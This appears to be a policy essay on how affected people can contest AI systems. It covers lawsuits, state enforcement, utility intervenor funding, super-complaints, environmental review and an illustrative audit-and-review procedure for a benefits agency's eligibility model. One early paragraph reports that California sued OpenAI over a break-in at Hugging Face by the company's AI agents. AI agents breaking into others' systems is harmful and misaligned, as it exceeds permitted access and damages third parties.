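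Legal fees can be a barrier even for people who win. The Hague court ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 in costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers, after almost two years of litigation. That amount follows a standard rate and has little to do with what such a case actually costs. Campaigning organisations can sometimes rely on donations or on lawyers who charge less. Under American civil rights laws, a losing defendant usually has to pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees, which gives lawyers a reason to take a good case for a client who can't pay.

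Despite these drawbacks, lawsuits have stopped more systems than most of the arrangements in the previous sections have. A judge can forbid the use of a system, while a New York audit doesn't oblige the employer to do anything, even if it reveals a very poor impact ratio. A pending suit can also lead to a settlement, since a company or city that expects to lose may prefer to negotiate the terms.

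### When the state sues instead

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by the company's AI agents. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Hugging Face could sue over its own losses, but most Californians could not, because the break-in did not harm them individually.

A public authority can often sue without identifying an injured person. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, the Attorney General can seek penalties and a court order, while a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The authority also pays its own lawyers. It can go to court even if a company's terms require users to settle disputes in private arbitration, because the authority never agreed to those terms.

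But the people affected cannot make the state sue, choose what it asks for or reject a weak settlement, and penalties normally go to the public treasury.

Official priorities can also change quickly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination laws, supported Mobley in 2024 when Workday tried to have his amended complaint dismissed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact theory, under which unequal effects alone can make a practice illegal. The agency's guidance on AI in hiring, which it had cited in Mobley's support, had also disappeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The case might have ended there if the agency alone could sue, but Mobley had his own right to sue and won his collective ruling three weeks after the order.

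### Why legislators leave out a private right of action

New York's bias audit law and the Illinois law on frontier developers both leave enforcement to public authorities. An affected person can still sue under other laws, but proving that an employer's software discriminates may take years, whereas showing that the employer posted no audit takes a few minutes. Without a private right of action, she also cannot use discovery to find out why the audit is missing, and she gets no compensation if the authority eventually acts.

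Legislators have reasons besides pressure from business for leaving out private lawsuits. They worry that lawyers will collect large fees over technical violations that hurt nobody, that small companies will settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial, and that judges will disagree about what a new law means. A specialised authority can set priorities and give a company time to correct an honest mistake. Sometimes a bill can pass only if it doesn't allow private lawsuits.

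Illinois has seen both the benefits and the dangers of letting individuals sue. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect data such as fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. The state's Attorney General would have been very unlikely to obtain as much for the users. But in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan could count as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingers to see their pay slips, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature responded by limiting each person to one payment for repeated scans by the same company, but it kept the right to sue.

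A statute that lets individuals sue does not always get them into court. The credit agency TransUnion used software that compared customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly flagged thousands of people who shared a name with someone on it. A federal statute allowed them to sue, but in 2021 the US Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the class had standing to claim damages. TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business, and in the Court's view a false alert in an unshared file was not in itself a concrete injury.

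Legislators who fear enormous damages could let people sue only for a court order and legal fees. A rejected applicant could then force an employer to publish its missing audit, but no one could seek billions for a late notice. To be compensated for the lost job, the applicant would still need a discrimination claim like Mobley's.

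## Procedures that other fields use to give the public power

A lawsuit usually begins after the harm, and the person who brings it has to find the evidence and the money. Some older fields of regulation let the public take part earlier. In California, a consumer group can oppose an electricity company's price rise and then have the company pay the group's legal fees. In Britain, certain consumer bodies can require a regulator to publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Legislators wrote these rules for electricity bills, shops and power stations, but a government could copy most of the rules to give benefit claimants a real say over the software that assesses them.

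### Paying for the other side in utility cases

Most American households can't choose who runs their local power lines, so a state commission decides what the company may charge. Much as in a court, the company presents evidence, opponents question its witnesses and call their own, and the commission must decide based on that record. Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues point out in *Powering Participation* (2026) that the company can recover the cost of its lawyers and experts from its customers. Without special rules, customers would pay for the company's argument for higher prices and have nobody to argue against it.

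Most states therefore have a public office, the consumer advocate, that represents customers. These offices can be short of money and may know little about how a decision will affect a particular town or group, so some states also offer intervenor compensation, which pays outside groups to take part.

Under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code*, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) "shall award" reasonable costs to a customer who made a "substantial contribution" to its decision and for whom taking part without payment imposes a significant financial hardship. Because the award is mandatory, the commission can't withhold money from a qualifying critic because it disliked the criticism. But a group that loses on every point may get nothing.

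Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 1804* sets out the steps for making a claim. A group must announce its intent to claim, with an estimate of its costs, within 30 days of the first procedural conference. It has 60 days from the final decision to file the claim. The company may object, and the commission has 75 days from the filing to decide, or longer if it audits the group's books.

These payments can change the result. In Michigan, according to Westbrook and colleagues, intervenors proposed other ways of setting prices, and households ended up paying about half of a proposed increase. The Environmental Defense Fund, which co-wrote their report, had nine claims for payment pending in California in August 2026, so it has an interest in praising such schemes. Still, anyone can check a commission's decision on prices.

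The main weakness is that groups can wait a long time for a decision on their claims. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists 136 claims that were still undecided on 3 August 2026. Of these, 114 had waited longer than the normal 75 days, and 34 had waited more than a year. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that opposes a nuclear power station, had been waiting since February 2024 for a decision on $481,535. A large charity can cover costs like that while it waits, but most neighbourhood groups can't. Several states are moving towards grants that pay a group's costs as they arise.

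### The super-complaint

Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, a consumer body that the government has designated can file a "super-complaint" with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The body must argue that a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers, but it doesn't have to find an injured customer or prove that any company broke the law. The CMA must publish a reply within 90 days, explaining what it will do, if anything, and why.

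In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones. The CMA replied that December and put the cost to customers at about £4 billion a year across five markets, including broadband and home insurance. The financial regulator later banned home and motor insurers from quoting existing customers a higher price than new ones, but the ban took effect only in January 2022, more than three years after the complaint, and did not cover other markets such as broadband.

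A super-complaint gives the group that files it control over the regulator's agenda for 90 days, but the regulator still makes the decision and can answer that it will do very little. When the consumer group Which? complained in 2015 about misleading supermarket offers, the CMA found some problems but concluded that they were not widespread.

The Online Safety Act 2023 extends the idea to Ofcom, the regulator of online platforms. An organisation can complain that a feature of online services, or the conduct of the companies that run them, is causing or risks causing significant harm to users or other members of the public. The organisation must meet published criteria, such as independence from the companies, but doesn't need to be on a government list. Ofcom accepts a complaint about a single service only if the matter is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people.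 The Act covers some AI chatbots, but not the software that an employer or a benefits office uses to assess people.

This procedure would fill a gap in the EU's AI Act, which lets anyone complain to an authority but sets no deadline for an answer. It also suits harms that are visible only across many cases, because Citizens Advice sees thousands of similar problems while each customer sees only her own bill.

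### The Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that European governments adopted in 1998, gives the public three rights in environmental matters. Any person may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to answer. The public may take part in decisions on projects such as power stations and large factories, early enough that "all options are open". People and environmental groups may also go to court if an authority violates these rights.

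Each right makes the others more useful. Residents who have read the emissions data can write a better objection, and an authority that expects a lawsuit has a reason to read that objection. The treaty also requires that court proceedings not be "prohibitively expensive". In England and Wales, a person who loses an environmental case of this kind normally pays no more than £5,000 of the other side's costs, and an organisation no more than £10,000.

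The treaty has opened courts to groups that could not previously use them. In Germany, the environmental group BUND sued over a permit for a coal power station that Trianel was building at Lünen. German law let such groups rely only on rules that protect individual rights, which excluded most rules that protect nature. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that environmental groups must also be able to rely on the EU's nature rules, and a German court annulled the permit that December. But Trianel had kept building throughout the case. It obtained a new permit, and the plant began operating in 2013.

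BUND's case shows the main gap in the treaty. Authorities only have to take "due account" of what the public tells them, and a lawsuit does not automatically stop the project. By the time BUND won, refusing a new permit would have meant abandoning a nearly finished power station.

### Environmental review in the United States

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they carry out or approve a project that would significantly affect the environment. Traditionally, an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and answers them in the final version. People the project would harm can sue if the statement is inadequate. The Act still allows an agency to go ahead with a harmful project once it has properly studied the damage.

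Such a duty can still change how an agency works. In 1971 opponents of a nuclear power station at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, persuaded a federal appeals court that the Atomic Energy Commission could not ignore environmental damage just because nobody had raised it at a hearing. The Commission had to rewrite its rules, which delayed new reactor licences for about a year and a half, but the power station opened in 1975.

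In May 2025, the Supreme Court made such victories much harder in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. The appeals court overturned the approval because the board had not sufficiently examined the extra drilling and refining the railway would lead to.

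No justice dissented when the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The majority called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and made three points:

- Judges must defer substantially to the agency on how widely and how deeply to study a project's effects.
- The agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells, that somebody else may build later.
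- A flaw in the statement is not enough to overturn an approval unless there is reason to think that the agency might otherwise have refused the project.

Opponents can rarely prove that a better assessment would have changed an agency's mind, so an agency that firmly wants a project now has less to fear from doing a sloppy one. A law that requires impact assessments for AI could have the same problem unless it states what happens when an assessment is bad.

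### Why a regulator needs a third party

The best-known theory of such arrangements, in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), starts from a dilemma. An inspector and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, so that the company fixes problems quickly and the inspector doesn't take it to court. But a long relationship also gives the company time to win over or bribe the inspector. Regulators can prevent this by rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, but then they also lose the cooperation.

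Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the close relationship between the regulator and the company and add a public-interest group to it, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and may sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite give workplace safety as the simplest example. A safety representative elected by the workers accompanies the inspector through the factory, attends the meeting at the end and receives the report. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and does nothing, the representative can start the enforcement action herself. Most Australian states had adopted something close to this when they wrote.

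Their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), expresses the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it regulates, as a formula. In simplified form, suppose a company breaks a rule. Punishing it would benefit the regulator by *g*, for instance because the regulator has done its job, and would cost the company *c*. A captured regulator gives the company's interests a weight *α* between 0 and 1, and its own interests the remaining weight. It punishes the company only if

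(1 − *α*) × *g* > *α* × *c*

If *g* is 2 and *c* is 3, the two sides are equal when *α* is 0.4, so a regulator that gives the company's interests more than 40% of the weight will let the violation pass. The public-interest group decides separately, using its own weights, so the company now has to win over both the regulator and the group. The group can also embarrass a regulator that does nothing, which raises *g*.

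The company may capture the group as well, and anyone appointed to watch the group would also need watching. Ayres and Braithwaite answer with "contestable guardianship", an idea they take from economics. A company with few competitors may still keep its prices low if it fears that high prices would attract new ones. Similarly, the leaders of a public-interest group will be more careful if rivals inside and outside the group can read the deals they make, accuse them of selling out and take their place.

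Braithwaite's experience suggests that the threat can work even when a group stays away. In the early 1980s, according to the 1991 article, an Australian consumer federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It declined other invitations "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes, so the committees knew it might still turn up.

The answer is clever, but it works only if rival groups exist, and a group that represents people leaving prison may be the only one in its state. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that tripartism will not work where the weaker side has no power base and no information, and they want the state to pay for experts. They also describe their case as purely theoretical. A critical article, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence,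 and expresses doubt that their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare.

None of the four older models provides every element of the theory. Intervenors in utility cases can get information and take part in the proceedings, environmental groups can get information and go to court, and whoever files a super-complaint is entitled only to an answer.

### What the proposals for AI add

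Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that voluntary participation leaves people under the developer's arbitrary power. They propose a legal requirement that every design team include an independent person or body trained in participation, who would suggest whom to involve and check that the developer took participants' views into account. The developer would have to disclose what participants told it and how it used their input, and participants could contest its account.

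An officer has one advantage over a statutory list of groups, because a hospital and a welfare office affect different people and no legislator can name them all. But Maas and Moreno Inglés do not specify who would appoint and pay the officer, or what would happen if the developer ignored her. They present the proposal as a preliminary idea and report no trial of it.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for a "Right to AI", a collective right to shape the aims, data and acceptable risks of AI systems. They adapt Arnstein's ladder into four stages: control through consumer feedback at the bottom, then control by companies, by government and finally by citizens. They recommend trusts that manage a community's data and local AI councils that start as advisers and may later gain the power to make decisions.

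Parts of this right exist in practice. In one of the nine case studies, a food charity's donors, volunteers, staff and recipients together designed an algorithm to decide who gets each donation. Tests on past data showed that it would send more food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had. In another, Māori groups in New Zealand set their own rules for sharing language data. But no government has enacted the right as a whole, and the plan for the councils omits the hardest step, because it gives a council that begins as an adviser no way to make the authorities give it more power.

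In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a Participation Ledger, a digital record that links each person's contribution to the change it led to and to a test that any authorised person can rerun. Suppose residents complain that a city's image generator draws parks without wheelchair paths. The ledger stores the complaint, the developer's correction and a set of test prompts. If a later version of the software fails the same test, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to ask the city to pause that function. The residents can also earn credits each time their test finds a fault, and the city may convert these credits into payment.

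This would solve a problem, since a software update can silently undo what a consultation achieved. Of the four urban projects that Mushkani examined, none fully documented how people's contributions had changed the system, and only one specified how it paid them. So far the ledger is only a specification with a basic technical check. Mushkani reports no use in a working public service and states that the ledger is not a legal instrument, so a city would have to bind itself and its suppliers by contract before a voucher could stop anything. The record could also expose people who criticise an authority they depend on.

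Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, ask what the public needs in order to challenge decisions about AI, and give three conditions:

- People must be able to organise, and groups must have formal ways to act together.
- Several partly independent bodies must hold power and check one another.
- The public must have information that does not come only from the company.

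The conditions also help find the weak point in an arrangement. For example, the board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive in 2023, then reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. OpenAI had formally separated its public mission from its business, but the board had not given outsiders a convincing reason for its decision. The conditions are not a ready-made procedure, but some laws partly meet them, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a right to platform data.

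### A benefits agency buys an eligibility model

Suppose a state agency wants to buy an AI model that flags housing benefit applications as probably ineligible. The procedure below combines parts of the older procedures with the audits described earlier. No jurisdiction has adopted it as a whole, and all its time limits and figures are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Illustrative time limit |
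|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency publishes its plan and writes to current claimants | Day 1 |
| Funded representation | An outside panel chooses and pays groups to represent claimants | Day 30 |
| Independent audit | An auditor tests the model on past applications | Day 90 |
| Objections | Groups and individuals respond to the plan and the audit | Day 120 |
| Written reply | The agency answers every distinct objection | Day 150 |
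| Pause | The agency may not sign the contract or use the model | Until day 180, or until a review ends |
| Review | A tribunal examines the agency's reply | Within 60 days of an application |
| Remedy | The tribunal can block, limit or allow the purchase | With the ruling |

*Notice.* The agency publishes the impact assessment and the draft contract with its plan. Claimants must have an enforceable right to this notice. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found that North Carolina's framework for state AI systems tells agencies to notify people who may be affected, but declares that it creates no enforceable right. In the example, any claimant can ask the tribunal to stop a purchase that the agency has not announced. The notice must answer the four questions the paper uses to test AI rules: who is affected, what harm the agency will track, where a person can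 complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake.

A tenants' association and a legal aid charity apply for funding to represent claimants. The panel, which is independent of the agency, gives them $100,000 from a 2% levy on the $5 million contract. It pays their bills monthly, so they don't wait years as groups in California do, and it pays even if they lose.

*Independent audit.* The state's audit office chooses the auditor. Companies that bid for the contract must agree to give the auditor access to the model. The auditor runs it on 10,000 past applications from people officials had found eligible after a full check. The model wrongly flags 600 of them, or 6%, which the company describes as a good result. The auditor also breaks the figures down by type of income.

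| Eligible applicants | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular earnings or none | 8,000 | 300 | 3.75% |
| Irregular earnings | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

An eligible cleaner whose hours change every week is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an eligible person with a steady wage is.

*Objections and written reply.* The tenants' association asks the agency not to use the model on people with irregular earnings. The agency has to agree or explain why not. It answers that an official will check every flag. It doesn't say how much time officials will have for each check, or give any evidence that they would overrule the software.

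*Pause.* The pause here is automatic, whereas in France a works council has to persuade a judge to suspend new software. The association has 30 days from the reply to apply for a review, and if it does, the pause continues until the tribunal rules. The agency can ask the tribunal to lift the pause early, but it must show that waiting would hurt claimants more than going ahead.

*Review.* The tribunal decides whether the agency's reply addressed the audit's main finding and was supported by evidence, not whether the model is a good idea. This reply did not meet that standard. After the Supreme Court's ruling on the Utah railway, an American legislature would be wise to state in the statute that an inadequate reply blocks the purchase. Otherwise, a court might decide that the agency would have bought the model anyway and let the purchase stand.

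*Remedy.* The tribunal allows the agency to buy the model but forbids its use on people with irregular earnings until a new audit shows that it is about as accurate for them as for everyone else. Claimants who already receive the benefit keep it until an official has heard their side. American law has a precedent in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Anyone the agency wrongly refuses gets the money they were owed. A significant update to the model restarts the procedure at the audit.

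Claimants could not veto the model under this procedure. If the company fixed the problem, the agency could use the model on everybody, even if every claimant still preferred a human official. Claimants would have about as much power as a well-enforced environmental law gives people who live near a planned power station, plus a paid expert and an automatic pause.

### Who may speak for claimants

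The tenants' association might not represent claimants well, since its members may mostly have steady jobs or it may depend on the agency for other grants. Even an honest group can become a permanent insider. California also pays groups that challenge insurers' price rises. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reports that one of them, Consumer Watchdog, received $1,427,280.80 in 2025. This was almost 97% of the total, and PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that only one other group received anything. Insurers pay these fees and may pass them on to their customers.

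The concentration shows that paying for representation does not by itself produce the rival groups that Ayres and Braithwaite's answer depends on. It does not show that Consumer Watchdog served customers badly. Few groups can afford the specialists such cases need, and a group that has learned the work will naturally do more of it. California's insurance commissioner has proposed changes to bring in more groups.

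Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two ways to give the public some control over which group is chosen. Political parties could state before an election which groups they would recognise and on what terms. Alternatively, the state could give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group, then fund and recognise the groups with the most vouchers. For the benefits agency, giving each claimant a voucher would work better, because a general election would let taxpayers choose the claimants' representative. But many claimants would probably not use their vouchers, so a well-organised group could win with few vouchers.

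A simpler protection is to prevent any group from giving away anyone else's rights. In the example, individual claimants can still object and apply for a review even if the tenants' association makes a deal with the agency. A captured group could then waste its funding, but it could not block a challenge. This would not help people who have never heard of the procedure, so the panel should reserve some money for groups that work with them, such as migrants' organisations and homeless shelters.

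### Delay and cost

The procedure adds six months to a purchase, or about eight if somebody asks for a review. Delays could become much longer, as they have in American environmental reviews. In 2020 the White House's environmental council calculated that an impact statement took four and a half years on average. Agencies wrote ever longer statements to protect themselves in court, and this delayed projects that included wind farms and public transport. Congress responded in 2023 with page limits and a general deadline of two years.

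Delay can harm the people the procedure is supposed to protect. If claimants wait ten weeks for a decision because the agency has too few staff, accurate software could get them their money sooner. Fixed deadlines help, as does the agency's right to ask for the pause to end early. The procedure should also apply only to systems that affect whether people get something important, so that a benefits agency can buy a spelling checker without an audit and a tribunal.

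Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, shows what can happen when a government skips such a review. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and correctly claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. On this basis, the government unlawfully demanded that about 430,000 people repay more than A$1.7 billion in benefits.

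Cohen and Suzor describe the many efforts needed to expose the scheme, including complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, a class action, an ombudsman's investigation, several parliamentary inquiries and a royal commission. An audit of a few hundred past cases would very likely have found the error before the first letter went out. Most reviews will not prevent harm on this scale, but one that did would justify many that found nothing.

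### Trade secrets

The company that sells the model will object to showing it to outsiders, some of whom may work for competitors. It has a fair reason to keep the program's code secret, but little reason to hide its error rates. The procedure can therefore let the auditor and one expert for the claimants examine the model under a confidentiality order, and let everybody read the test results. If the company and the expert disagree about what is secret, the tribunal reviews the material and decides.

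A government that buys software can also make access to it a condition of bidding, a power the courts lacked in the cases about Dutch welfare fraud and Houston's teachers. Companies that object can sell to someone else. Cohen and Suzor suggest letting public-interest groups enforce such terms in government AI contracts. An agency may be reluctant to insist on an audit clause with a supplier it gets on well with, and a tenants' association, for example, could then enforce the clause instead.

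This would not work as well when a private company buys the software. A legislature would have to require the access by law, which New York City did not do for vendors of hiring software.

### Models whose public nobody can list

The example is easy in one respect, because the agency knows who its claimants are. The developer of a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude doesn't know who will use it next year, for what purpose, or on whom. Cohen and Suzor note that the public of such a model shifts and grows as people find new uses for it. To notify everyone the model might affect, the developer would have to send letters to most of the world.

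Most of the difficulty disappears if the procedure applies to each use of a model rather than to the model itself. When a benefits agency builds its eligibility software on a general-purpose model, the affected people are still the agency's claimants, and they can have the finished software tested regardless of who trained the model. Local surveillance ordinances work similarly, since a council reviews only the cameras its own police want, not every camera the manufacturer sells.

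But some harms come from the model itself, such as a tendency to rate writing in certain dialects as less intelligent. If fifty agencies used that model, each would need its own audit to find the fault, and none could correct it. A super-complaint is a better tool because nobody has to list the affected public in advance. A legal aid charity that saw the same problem in several agencies could bring the evidence to a regulator with authority over the developer, and the regulator would have to publish an answer within 90 days. If the law also let the charity challenge an unreasonable answer in court, the regulator could not dismiss the complaint without good reason.

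A complaint of this kind would come after some people had already been harmed, and a regulator could act only within its own territory. Speakers of a dialect in a country without such a regulator would have no right to insist that the developer correct the model there. The developer would often correct it everywhere anyway, because maintaining a separate model for each country is expensive.
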